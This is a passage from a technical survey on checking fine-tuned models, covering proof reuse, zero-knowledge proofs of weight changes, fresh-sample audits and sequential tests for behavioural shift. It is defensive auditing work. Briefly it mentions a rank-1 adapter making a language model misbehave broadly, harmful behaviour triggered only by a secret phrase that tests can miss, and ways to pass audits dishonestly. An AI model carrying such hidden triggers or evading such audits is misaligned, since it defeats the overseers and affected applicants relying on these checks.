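A client that trains only the last layer can sometimes keep the old proof without running a tool. Ugare and colleagues prove this for properties that require some combination of the outputs to stay above zero. Let m be the smallest margin by which the old proof succeeded in any case, and η the greatest possible length of the vector entering the last layer. For a property of a single output, the proof still works if the change to the last layer's weights has a total length of at most m/η. For a comparison between two classes' scores, the limit is m/(√2η).

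In the tiny network, m is 0.5 and η is 1, so the limit is 0.5. Changing the last layer's two weights from (−1, −1) to (−1.2, −1.1) is a change of length 0.22, so the approval still holds. Changing them to (−1.6, −1) is a change of length 0.6, which exceeds the limit and, in this case, breaks the property. The old proof thus certifies a small region of weights around the original ones.

After a larger change, the tool has to analyse the last layer again but can reuse its results for the earlier ones. Wei and Liu store the range of signals that can enter the last layer in each case. They tested this on their motion-prediction network, which has 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and trained only the last layer. Reusing the old splits cut the average checking time from 11.4 seconds to 3.9, and using the stored ranges cut it to 0.47. Adding intervals around the weights cut it to 0.12, but the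 share of inputs verified fell from 94.4% to 93.7%.

The stored ranges were proved for layers that have not changed, so they remain true. They hold for any new head, even one for a different task, but only for the inputs the provider analysed.

### Checking old contradictions

Some tools check a property by writing the network as logical constraints, adding the constraint that the output breaks the property, and searching for values that satisfy them all. If no such values exist, the property holds. The proof that none exist is split into cases, each ending in a contradiction, such as a quantity that must be at least 0.3 but cannot exceed 0.2.

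*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepInc, a tool that returns to each contradiction in the old proof and recalculates the limits with the new weights. If the contradiction has disappeared, DeepInc searches that branch again. If the old network had a counterexample, DeepInc first looks for a new one in the same branch. DeepInc uses the old proof only to decide where to search, and Yang and colleagues prove that its answers are always correct.

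The tests of DeepInc used five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 neurons, and randomly changed their weights by up to 5%. DeepInc was faster than starting from scratch in 81% of cases and halved the total time. It could close between 86% and 89% of the old branches without a new search, and this share did not fall steadily as the changes grew.

However, none of the changes to the networks altered whether a property held. The experiment therefore did not test the case that matters most to a lender, where fine-tuning breaks a property. When DeepInc was slower at finding a counterexample, the new counterexample was always in a different branch from the old one, which suggests that larger changes in behaviour would reduce the benefit of reusing a proof.

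Reusing a contradiction without checking it would be unsafe. In the tiny network, the two neurons are never on together, so a tool could record this and skip that combination later. If fine-tuning changes the second neuron to ReLU(0.2 − x), both are on at x = 0.1, and the tool would skip inputs it needs to check.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) therefore reuses such facts only when the network is unchanged and the new question is narrower. The paper proves that a combination impossible over one range of inputs is also impossible over any smaller range within it. Reusing these facts made its tool 1.35 times faster at finding certified radii on a digit network, and 1.92 times faster on a spacecraft-docking problem that required splitting the input range. The lender cannot take these facts from the provider's network, but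 it can collect its own while certifying the fine-tuned one. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also reuses work between questions about one network, by starting each search from the cases where the previous search ended.

### Proof templates

A tool can also save a proof about the later layers of a network as a template. A template is a box of possible signals at some middle layer, with a proof that every signal in the box leads to the right decision. When a new question produces signals that all lie inside the box, the tool can stop at that layer and reuse the saved proof for the rest.

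If fine-tuning changes only the layers before the template, the proof still holds. If it changes any later layer, the tool must prove the template again for the new weights. Repeating the proof can be worthwhile if the template can then be used to answer many questions. An earlier tool, FANC, transfers templates between approximate versions of a network, such as quantised ones. It handles only certain kinds of input change, such as changes confined to a patch of an image. The method it builds on is also incomplete, so FANC may fail to prove a property that is true.

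Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, work out when templates save time. Suppose a network has ten layers, the template comes after the fourth, and 80% of questions match it. The tool avoids 0.8 × 6/10, or 48%, of the work, minus the work of making and checking the template. If only 5% match, it avoids 3%, and making and checking the template can easily take more work than that.

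In their main tests, the usual choice of layers made verification up to 1.91 times faster on some networks and 1% to 14% slower on others. Their tool, FastCert, tries 200 questions, then either chooses the layers or stops using templates. For one digit network, this raised the share of matches from 0.5% to 88.7%, turning a slowdown into a 17% speedup. These tests reused templates for new questions about unchanged networks of at most 8,448 neurons, so they do not show how much time a client would save after fine-tuning.

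### Reusing noisy votes

Randomised smoothing certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of an input. If fine-tuning changes few of the answers on these copies, the old vote can help certify the new model. Like accuracy, the winning class's share of the vote can fall by no more than the share of copies on which the old and new models disagree.

Suppose the old certificate guaranteed that the winning class gets at least 80% of the votes on noisy copies of one application, which gives a certified radius of 0.42 with σ = 0.5. The lender runs both models on 1,000 noisy copies of that application and finds no disagreements. With 99.9% confidence, the models disagree on at most 0.7% of all possible copies, so the winning class's new share is at least 79.3% and the radius is at least about 0.41. If the lender instead held a fresh vote on 1,000 copies and 80% went to the winning class, the certified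 radius would be only about 0.35, because the margin of error is wider for a rate near 80% than for one near zero. The new certificate relies on both the old limit on the share and the new limit on disagreement, so its chance of error is at most the sum of theirs.

*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports that reusing the original model's guarantees made certification up to 4.1 times faster for models that were quantised or had some of their weights removed (pruned). *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) adapts the approach to models that relate images to text.

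The advantage disappears if fine-tuning changes many answers. If the models could disagree on 20% of the noisy copies, the lender could guarantee a share of only 60% and a radius of 0.13, even if most of the changes favoured the winning class. A full new vote would then be better.

The old votes also apply only to the inputs that the provider certified. If the lender fine-tunes repeatedly, it could still benefit by taking one full vote for each of its own test applicants and reusing the results for later versions.

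### Updating only a few weights

*Sparse Transfer Learning Accelerates and Enhances Certified Robustness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reuses the calculations behind the votes. The method fine-tunes only a small share of the weights. To run the new network on a noisy image, it adds the effect of the changed weights to the old network's stored results.

The table shows results for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 when training updated weights in whole channels, the groups of weights that a convolutional layer applies together. Training could switch which channels it updated, and it penalised changes in the range of each neuron's output.

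| Share of weights updated | Verification time saved | Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.1% | 57.0% |
| 4% | 82.2% | 59.4% |
| 8% | 72.8% | 60.6% |
| 32% | 33.1% | 61.4% |
| 64% | 15.8% | 61.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 62.2% |

Saving 70% to 80% of the time therefore lowers certified accuracy by roughly 2 to 3 points. Updating scattered individual weights gave higher accuracy but saved much less time (29.1% when 8% of the weights changed). Accuracy fell less when the client had little data. In a test on faces with 1% of the usual training data, updating 2% of the weights in dense blocks lowered certified accuracy from 54.2% to 52.7%.

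The calculation, as Li and colleagues describe it, seems to omit the effect of changed signals passing through unchanged weights. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 2 and the next multiplies by 3, so an input of 1 becomes 2 and then 6. If fine-tuning changes the first multiplier to 3, the correct output is 9. But the second layer's stored result stays at 6 because that layer's weight has not changed. The paper does not explain how the method accounts for this effect, and it does not prove that the votes match those of the new network. Without such a proof, the certificate may not apply to the model that the client deploys. Calculating the missing effect would probably reduce the time saved.

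The method also needs the same inputs for the old and new tasks. A lender with new applicants would have no stored results to start from.

### New applicants and new tasks

Changing the applicants or the task can make most of an old proof irrelevant, even if the weights have barely changed. For a new applicant, the lender can still try the old splits, because they divide the whole set of possible inputs. But the old bounds covered a range around someone else's application, so the tool has to recalculate them, and the old splits may work badly for the new applicant.

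Fine-tuning a model for a new task usually changes the property that has to be proved. Suppose the provider proved that small changes to an application never lift the score for "default" above the score for "repay". If the lender replaces the head with one that chooses among three repayment plans, those two scores no longer exist. The lender has to define robustness for the three plans and write a new proof. The old margins between "repay" and "default" can't be used in that proof, but stored ranges for the encoder can shorten it if the encoder is unchanged.

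Size is also an obstacle. The largest network in IVAN's tests had 9,508 neurons, and large language models usually have no complete proof to reuse.

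## How can an outsider check what the client changed?

A certified region of weights is useful to a regulator only if someone can check that the lender stayed inside it. The same is true of a promise to freeze the encoder or to train only a small adapter. If the lender hands over its new weights, the certifier can subtract the old ones to see what changed. But the lender may want to keep its weights secret from competitors. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that exposed weights also make a model easier to attack and can leak information about the training data, which here describes past borrowers.

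The certifier therefore needs evidence about weights it cannot see. The client can provide this cryptographically by fixing its weights with a commitment and then proving a statement about them.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The client feeds its weights and a random number into a public function and publishes the short result, which is the commitment. It is hiding, meaning nobody can work out the weights from it, and binding, meaning the client cannot later claim that it contained different weights. The random number prevents an attacker from guessing the weights. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, a 2023 paper on training a shared model, notes that weight changes are small numbers, so an attacker could easily recover them without the randomness.

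A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement about the committed weights is true and reveals nothing else. In one of the simplest, the client shows that it knows the number x inside a commitment:

1. The client commits to a second, random number m.
2. The certifier picks a random number c.
3. The client reveals m + cx.

Some kinds of commitment let anyone add two of them, or multiply one by a known number, without opening them. The certifier can therefore combine the two commitments and check that the answer matches. The answer reveals nothing about x, because m is random and unknown and the arithmetic wraps around at a huge prime number. A client that doesn't know x could prepare a correct answer for at most one value of c, and would almost certainly receive a different value.

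The client must commit before it learns c. Software usually computes c from the commitments, so the client can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

### Proving that a change has low rank

*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) applies these tools to fine-tuning. A trusted provider publishes a commitment to the original weights. The client, who need not be trusted, publishes a commitment to the new weights and a proof about the difference. A verifier, such as a regulator, decides which differences to allow and checks the proof. The verifier can require the change in each block of weights to be low-rank, sparse or small, and each requirement has its own kind of proof.

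The low-rank proof suits LoRA. A matrix has rank at most r if it is a sum of r matrices, each formed by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. Suppose fine-tuning changes a 2 × 2 block by a matrix with rows (2, 4) and (6, 12). The second row is three times the first, so the rank is 1. The entries can also serve as the coefficients of a polynomial, which then splits into a part with only X and a part with only Y:

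2 + 4Y + 6X + 12XY = (1 + 3X)(2 + 4Y).

A change of rank r splits into r such products, f₁(X)g₁(Y) to f_r(X)g_r(Y). The proof uses this fact:

1. The client commits to the polynomial for its new weights and to all the f's and g's. The provider has already committed to the polynomial for the old weights.
2. The verifier picks random values x and y.
3. The client reveals the value of every polynomial at that point, and proves that each value matches its commitment.
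4. The verifier checks that the new weights' value minus the old weights' value equals f₁(x)g₁(y) + … + f_r(x)g_r(y).

At x = 5 and y = 7, both sides of the example equal 480. If the client had secretly changed the last entry by 13 instead of 12, the change would have rank 2. The left side would then be 515 while the right side stayed at 480, so the verifier would reject the proof. With these f and g, the verifier would miss this change only if x or y were zero. For a 4,096 × 4,096 block, the chance that a change of too high a rank passes is below 2⁻²⁴³. The proof is 2.2 KB whatever the size of the block.

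The test is exact, so an honest client can fail it because of rounding. If the client's software had rounded the last entry from 12 to 13, the verifier would have rejected that change too. A client that merges its adapter into the original matrices has to use arithmetic that keeps the difference between the merged and original matrices exactly low-rank.

Step 3 also reveals slightly too much. The value for the new weights depends on all of them, so someone with a leaked copy of the model could use that value to confirm that the copy is genuine. The proofs that Zhong and colleagues describe avoid this by opening only masked versions of secret values.

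### Sparse changes and small changes

For a sparse change, the client commits to a list of the weights it changed and by how much, and proves that the list has at most k entries. The verifier then picks a random multiplier for every weight in the block. Using these multipliers, the client proves that the weighted sum of the actual changes equals the weighted sum of the declared ones.

Suppose the lender declares that it changed only the constant in the first toy loan model, from −5 to −9, but it also changed the second weight from 4 to 5. With multipliers of 2, 7 and 1, the weighted sum is −4 for the declared changes and 3 for the actual ones, so the proof fails.

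The proof that a change is small has a flaw. The aim is to show that the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most ε. The verifier draws m lists of random plus and minus signs. For each list, the client proves that the sum of the changes with those signs lies between −τ and τ, where

τ = ε√(2 ln(2m/δ)).

A client that respects the limit fails with a probability of at most δ. The verifier also needs a client with a much larger change to probably fail. With 40 lists and δ = 0.005, the theorem in *Fine-Tuning Integrity* implies that a change that passes is almost certainly no longer than 1.35ε. But the theorem's proof needs a lemma that limits how often the sums are small, and the lemma it uses limits how often they are large.

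The claim is false for some changes. If the client changes a single weight by an amount a, every sum is a or −a, so the change passes whenever a is at most τ, which is 4.4ε with these settings. Shang and colleagues report catching 498 of 500 changes that were 1.5 times the limit and spread over many weights, but the stated threshold would catch only about 13% of such changes.

The 2023 paper on shared training has a sounder test. It uses normally distributed multipliers instead of signs and adds up the squares of the results. This total divided by the squared length of the change follows a chi-square distribution, whatever the change. The verifier can therefore calculate the probability of each kind of error. With 1,000 lists of multipliers, a change of up to 1.2 times the limit will very likely pass, and one of 1.4 times the limit or more will almost certainly fail.

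### A test on GPT-2, and a limit on short proofs

Shang and colleagues tested their system on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, after fine-tuning it with a rank-8 LoRA adapter. They divided the model into 73 blocks: 48 with a rank limit, 24 with a size limit and one with a limit on the number of changed weights. The proof was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the list of changes. It took about 6 minutes to produce on one processor core and 10.5 milliseconds to check. When they lowered the rank limit to 4, the adapter failed the check in every layer.

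These figures are a better guide to how the method scales than to the resources it would need in use, because the prototype simulates the polynomial commitments. The 24 blocks with a size limit, which account for 1.6 MB of the proof, also depend on the flawed test.

Shang and colleagues prove that a proof can be short only if the rules restrict the form of the change. If a client may change up to a fixed share of the weights in any way, the proof must grow in proportion to the number of weights. If a shorter proof were possible, two people with long lists of numbers could use it as a short message to find out whether their lists were nearly the same or very different, and mathematicians have shown that no short message can do this.

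However, the theorem covers only proofs that a client with unlimited computing power could not fake. Most practical proofs, including the ones in the same paper, assume that the client cannot break the cryptography. Under that assumption, an existing general-purpose system called Groth16 can prove the exact size of any change with a 192-byte proof, but it takes about 11 hours for one 4,096 × 4,096 block, compared with 19 seconds for the test with random signs.

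A faster exact proof of size may be possible. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, which proves the value of a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. The squared length of a change is such a sum, with 2²⁴ terms for that block. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the sumchecks for most of the matrix multiplications in models with over a billion weights took only 4 to 6 seconds on one graphics processor. Liang, Guo and colleagues did not time a proof of the size of a change.

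### Permitted weights and permitted behaviour

A client can obey any of these limits and still build a harmful model. If the limit were one changed weight, the lender could move the constant in its loan model to −1,000, and the model would refuse almost everyone. A rank limit does not restrict size either, so a client could multiply an adapter by 1,000 and still pass. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) builds on work in which fine-tuning with a rank-1 adapter made a language model misbehave well beyond the subject of its training data. Such an adapter would pass any rank limit, though it is unclear how robust the effect is, which is the question in the paper's subtitle.

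A small change to the weights can matter if the model has many inputs. Suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs and fine-tuning raises every weight by 0.01. The change has a length of only 1, but it adds 100 points to the score of an applicant whose inputs are all 1.

A sensitivity bound would connect the weights to the decisions. It sets a limit L on how far the score can move per unit of change in the weights, so a proof that the weights changed by at most ε also guarantees that the score moves by at most Lε. For a linear model with a fixed constant, L is the length of the input. The applicant at (2, −1) scores 2 under the weights (3, 4), and the length of that input is 2.24. If the verifier knows that the weights moved by at most 0.5, the score is still at least 0.88 and the approval stands.

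This reasoning fails with the flawed test. The lender could lower the first weight from 3 to 1, which is four times the permitted change, and still pass the test every time. The applicant would then score −2 and be refused.

Large networks rarely have a useful value of L, but a certified box of weights doesn't need one. Zhong and colleagues use range proofs, which show that each number in a committed list lies between two limits. A client could use these to prove, without revealing its weights, that they are all inside the box. The proof would have to cover every weight, but the verifier would then know that the property holds for the provider's population.

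The client could also prove how it trained the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves that a model was trained from a public starting point, using an approved procedure and a dataset to which the client had committed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that LoRA training followed the correct calculations. According to Xia and colleagues, proving each training step this way takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A run of 1,000 steps would take one and a half to three days to prove. The verifier would still not know whether the model is accurate or fair, since correct training on bad data produces a bad model.

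### Proving the property itself

The client can instead certify its new model and prove in zero knowledge that the certificate is correct. Zhong and colleagues do this for robustness with a system called PANDA. The client runs an ordinary verification tool on its secret weights, commits to the weights and every bound the tool calculated, and proves that each bound follows from the earlier ones.

This takes less computation than proving every step the tool took, because the client only has to show that the final bounds are valid. For example, the tool may search for a straight line that stays above an S-shaped activation function over some interval. However long the search took, the proof only has to check the line at four points: the two ends of the interval and the two points where the curve is as steep as the line.

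PANDA's proofs cover a version of the network with rounded weights. In the tests, PANDA confirmed every claim that the ordinary tool had confirmed, but Zhong and colleagues have not proved that rounding is always harmless. Their prototype also leaves out the masking that makes the proofs zero-knowledge. They expect masking to add only a small constant factor to the running time.

Other systems prove a model's fairness or its test scores. *FairZK* (2025) bounds a model's unfairness using its weights and summary information about the inputs, so it doesn't need a particular dataset. Liang and colleagues prove a language model's score on texts that an auditor chooses. The score can measure prediction error, a gap between groups or a tendency to refuse harmful requests. The client can also prove that the model improved on an earlier one.

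| What the client proves | System | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change is within set limits | Shang and colleagues | 124 million | 6.2 minutes |
| One training step was correct | *VeriLoRA* | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes |
| The decision is robust at one input | Zhong and colleagues | 2.9 million | 4 to 6 minutes |
| The model is fair | *FairZK* | 47 million | 5.7 minutes |
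| The score on one text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) | Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 2.2 minutes, for the main operations |

The times come from different hardware, and some cover only a small part of what a certifier would want to check. Proving robustness for 1,000 applicants at four minutes each would take almost three days on one core, although the client could run the proofs in parallel. A benchmark of 1,000 texts would take about 36 hours for a model with 13 billion weights.

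### Why the test data must be fresh

A proof about a test set that the client already knew guarantees nothing about other applicants, and a dishonest client can exploit this, as Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. They also give a protocol that avoids the problem:

1. The client commits to its finished model.
2. The auditor draws a new random sample from the population and sends it to the client.
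3. The client proves in zero knowledge that the committed model reaches the pass mark on that sample.

The order matters because Hoeffding's inequality requires a sample that had no influence on the model. Normally an auditor has to trust the client on this, but here the commitment proves that the client finished the model before the sample existed.

Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes the test very likely has the property in the whole population, to within a margin. Suppose the auditor wants the lender's model to be right at least 85% of the time. With 10,000 applicants and a margin of 2 percentage points, the pass mark is 87%. A model whose true accuracy is below 85% has less than a 0.1% chance of passing, and one whose true accuracy is at least 89% is almost certain to pass.

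The margin for a demographic parity gap is twice as wide, because the auditor must estimate two approval rates. With 10,000 applicants in the smaller group, an auditor who measures a gap of 3 points can conclude that the true gap is at most 7, with about a 0.1% chance of error. The auditor doesn't need to know who repaid.

Once the client has seen the sample, the auditor cannot reuse it to test the next version of the model. The auditor should also count failed attempts. If a lender submits 100 inadequate models and the auditor tests each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes the accuracy audit could be as high as 7%.

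### Checking which model is in use

After passing an audit, the lender could still use a different model for real decisions. Luck and colleagues describe a remedy in which every decision comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model made it. Producing such proofs has been very slow for language models. Xia and colleagues cite a system that needs over 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 2,048-token text through a model with 13 billion weights. They also list a much faster system from the company Attestable, which reports proving 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights.

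Xia and colleagues also describe less demanding ways to check that a company is running the model it promised. Special hardware can be used to confirm which software it is running, but customers then have to trust the chip's maker. Several providers can run the same calculation and compare results, which works if at least one of them is honest. A customer can also compare statistical fingerprints of a model's internal signals, which takes little computation but gives weaker assurance than a cryptographic proof.

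## What testing does a fine-tuned model need?

A cryptographic commitment can fix which model an auditor tests, but somebody still has to decide what to test, on which cases and on how many. After fine-tuning its loan model, a lender can work through five steps:

1. Describe the change: which weights are different (the head, an adapter or all of them), whether the applicants are new, and whether the task is new.
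2. Check whether each old guarantee still covers the new model. It does if it holds for any weights, or for a certified region that contains the new ones, and if it is about the lender's own applicants.
3. Recompute the guarantees whose method still works.
4. Test whatever remains on fresh cases from the lender's own use.
5. Monitor the model in use, and return to the first step when something changes.

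Suppose the lender still predicts repayment or default, but its applicants are younger than the provider's. The table shows what the lender has to do if it trains only the head, and if it also changes the encoder with LoRA.

| Property | Only the head changed | LoRA changed the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Certify the new head, reusing any proven limit on the encoder's sensitivity | Certify the whole new model |
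| Parity gap | If the encoder has a finite number of cells, count the lender's applicants in each and recalculate the limit | Compare approval rates between groups of fresh applicants |
| Accuracy | Test on fresh applicants with known outcomes | The same |
| Coverage of answer sets | Recalibrate on fresh applicants with known outcomes | The same |

If the lender had also changed the task, for example to choosing a repayment plan, it would first have to define each property again.

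To estimate a parity gap, an outside auditor mainly needs data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained networks to estimate the gaps of 1,650 small classifiers. More queries and computing power improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internal signals did. Internal access mattered more for detecting a developer who reported false answers. The classifiers had only five inputs and used synthetic data, so the results could differ for a real loan model.

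### Testing the version that will make decisions

Before testing, the lender should finalize everything that affects a decision, including the software and number format. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept models, records and cut-offs fixed and varied the computer's arithmetic. With strict 32-bit arithmetic, a language model with 4 billion weights made the same 204,204 decisions on three different processors as it did with 64 bits. Running the same model with 8-bit numbers changed 1,789 of 69,370 mortgage decisions, or 2.6%.

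A model with 24 billion weights classified 45% of people as employed when run at full precision and 54% when run with 8-bit numbers. Its parity gap between men and women fell from 5.7 points to 4.2, so it passed a 5-point limit that it had failed at full precision. But when Zhang and Chu moved the cut-off so that both versions selected the same number of people, the 8-bit version failed too. The gap had narrowed because the 8-bit version selected more people, so the lower precision had not clearly made the model fairer.

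A lender that tests a model at full precision and then compresses it to save money has therefore tested a different model from the one it uses. Smaller differences in arithmetic that left the stored weights unchanged altered at most 0.065% of the language models' decisions and no verdicts in the main tests.

### How many cases a test needs

The table gives margins at 95% confidence. The lender subtracts the accuracy margin from its measured accuracy and adds the parity margin to its measured gap. The last column shows the highest failure rate still plausible after trials with no failures.

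| Cases (in each group, for parity) | Accuracy margin | Parity gap margin | Failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 points | 19.2 points | At most 3.0% |
| 300 | 7.1 points | 11.1 points | At most 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 6.1 points | At most 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 2.2 points | 3.5 points | At most 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 1.9 points | At most 0.03% |

The accuracy and parity margins come from Hoeffding's inequality. Applying it directly to the parity gap requires 1,476 people per group for a margin of 5 points. A simpler method estimates each group's approval rate to within 2.5 points and adds the two margins. This requires 3,506 people per group, but it also gives the lender a valid margin for each group's approval rate.

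The last column uses a different calculation. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.16%.

These figures hold only if the test cases are independent. A model that fails on one wording of a question will often fail on the others, so a hundred rewordings of each of 30 questions are not 3,000 independent trials. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used six wordings of each question and found that the similarity among wordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. A lender whose test cases include several loans to the same borrower has the same problem and should sample borrowers instead of loans.

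Small clients often cannot reach these numbers. Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants a year, of whom 300 belong to a minority group. The margin of error on its measured parity gap is 8.5 points, so a measured gap of 3 points shows only that the true gap is at most 11.5 points. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the lender would have to collect data on applicants for nearly three years, and the applicant population would have to stay the same throughout.

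Groups this small are common. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models, divided its test patients into 78 groups with a median size of 308. The smallest group, uninsured Black patients, had 30 people, which makes the parity margin at least 25 points however large the other group is.

Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out. If a lender refuses 40% of applicants overall, it would refuse all three applicants from a group 6.4% of the time by chance alone. An ordinary test at the 5% level therefore could not detect discrimination even if the lender refused all three.

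A small lender can report the wide margin of error, make a weaker claim or combine data from several branches with similar applicants. To test for parity, it can use every new applicant, including those it refuses. A small test is still less informative than a large one, and a lender that finds no significant gap among 30 people has learned very little about whether a gap exists.

### A sequential test for changes in behaviour

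The lender may also want to know whether its customer-service model now answers differently from the original. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give a test that needs only query access to both models and a way of scoring answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The user chooses a tolerance, ε, and a maximum false-alarm rate, α. The test then works like a series of bets:

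1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Send the next prompt to both models and score their answers. Call the old model's score b and the new model's score b′.
3. Put both scores through a small neural network, φ, which has been trained only on earlier prompts and whose outputs lie between −½ and ½. Multiply the stake by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/exp(ε).
4. If the stake has reached 1/α, stop and report a shift. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and continue with the next prompt.

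The stake tends to grow if φ has learned to distinguish the two models' scores. With α at 5%, the test reports a shift when the stake reaches 20. If φ(b) − φ(b′) were 0.2 for every prompt, the stake would pass 20 at the 17th prompt with no tolerance, and at the 23rd with a tolerance of 0.05.

The tolerance limits the largest average difference that any permitted φ could find between the two models' scores. If the true difference is no larger than ε, each step multiplies the stake by at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε) on average, which is never more than 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This lets the lender check the result after every prompt and stop at the first alarm. Doing this with an ordinary test would produce too many false alarms.

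Richter and colleagues first tried the test with no tolerance. They fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral on harmful answers and saved ten versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs of 2,000 samples, and it detected more distant versions sooner. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

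They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, which increased its average toxicity. With a tolerance of 0.0038, about the difference that a change in sampling settings makes, the test flagged all five versions in every run of 4,000 samples. It flagged fewer as they raised the tolerance. The most toxic version, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than another model that had been deliberately trained to refuse less.

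A translation experiment compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a separate multilingual model. The test found a difference in nearly all runs after only 100 samples. But Aya was the better translator, with an average quality score of 0.297 compared with 0.168, so the test had flagged an improvement. When the test finds a difference, the client still has to check whether the scores have become worse. The experiment also doesn't show how well the test detects damage to translation from fine-tuning, because Aya is not a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.

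The test can miss isolated changes, such as harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase. Its results also depend on the scoring program, and programs that judge harmful language can be unreliable.

### Why the absence of an alarm is not enough

The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, not to the chance of missing a real change after a given number of prompts. Each prompt multiplies the stake by less than two, so if a client stopped after four prompts, the stake could not reach 20, however much the model had changed.

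A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new model. As *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains, the test assumes that the model is worse by more than a chosen margin unless the data provide enough evidence to reject this.

Suppose the lender will accept a loss of accuracy of at most 3 points. It tests the old and new models on about 430 of its own applicants, and the models' predictions differ for 10% of them. The new model scores 1 point lower, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. This drop is not statistically significant in an ordinary test. But the true drop could be as large as 3.5 points, so the model fails the non-inferiority test. With about 1,200 applicants and the same measured drop, the margin of error would shrink to 1.5 points and the model would pass.

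Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, write the two rules side by side. Let D be the measured change in the score (negative if the new model is worse), σ its standard error, ε the largest acceptable loss, and z about 1.645 for 95% confidence. The client releases the model if

D + zσ ≥ −ε (no detected harm), or

D − zσ ≥ −ε (non-inferiority).

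A noisier test has a larger standard error (σ), which makes the first rule easier to pass and the second harder. Suppose the true loss is 20 points, the acceptable loss is 5, and σ is 10. The first rule then releases the model 56% of the time and the second less than 0.1% of the time.

The difference can be even larger when a client tests many groups. In a simulation with 32 groups and 512 cases in each, one group's loss was slightly larger than the rules allowed. A client looking for significant harm, with the usual correction for 32 tests, would have released the model in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a client using an exact non-inferiority test.

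The stricter rule also rejects good models if the sample is too small. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on images of handwritten digits, it returned the old model every time, even in an experiment where the updates improved average accuracy. Keeping the old model is less useful to a lender if that model performs badly on its applicants. The lender should also set a minimum accuracy, since a new model can be no worse than the old one and still be unfit for use.

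### Reducing the number of labels

Labels are usually the most expensive part of an accuracy test, and the client can avoid many of them by labelling only cases on which the original and fine-tuned models disagree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this idea in a sequential test. If the models disagree rarely enough on unlabelled cases, the fine-tuned model passes without any labels. Otherwise, the client labels a sample of the disagreements until it has enough evidence to decide whether the model passes.

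Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and new models, including LoRA versions of language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The method passed 56% of the harmless updates without any labels. When it needed labels, it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for a method that labelled every case.

The guarantee requires that every disagreement have some chance of being labeled, and that the choice of which to label not depend on the outcome. A lender may have trouble meeting these conditions because it learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. If the old model is still making the decisions, the lender never sees outcomes for applicants whom only the new model would approve. It could lend to a random sample of them, at some financial risk, or state clearly that its accuracy claim excludes them.

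*Suitability Filter* tests a model without needing the true outcomes. It estimates the probability that each answer is correct, then uses a non-inferiority test to compare the client's data with the original test data. The result is only as reliable as those estimates, which can be inaccurate on a new population.

### Repeated runs and updates

Two fine-tuning runs with the same data can produce models with different safety scores, so the client has to test the exact version it will use. If it uses the test data to choose among several versions, it also has to correct for the number of versions tested. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 versions that were all slightly worse than permitted. When they tested each at the 5% level on the same data and released any that passed, a bad model got through in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of versions reduced this to 3.0%. The client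 doesn't need this correction if it chooses one version using development data and tests only that one on fresh cases.

Small apparent improvements are especially unreliable. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) studied model updates on five collections of datasets. When updates were accepted for any gain on the validation data, 12.5% to 25.6% of them brought no improvement on separate data. That share was 38% to 64% for gains of at most half a point, and at most 4% for gains above 2 points.

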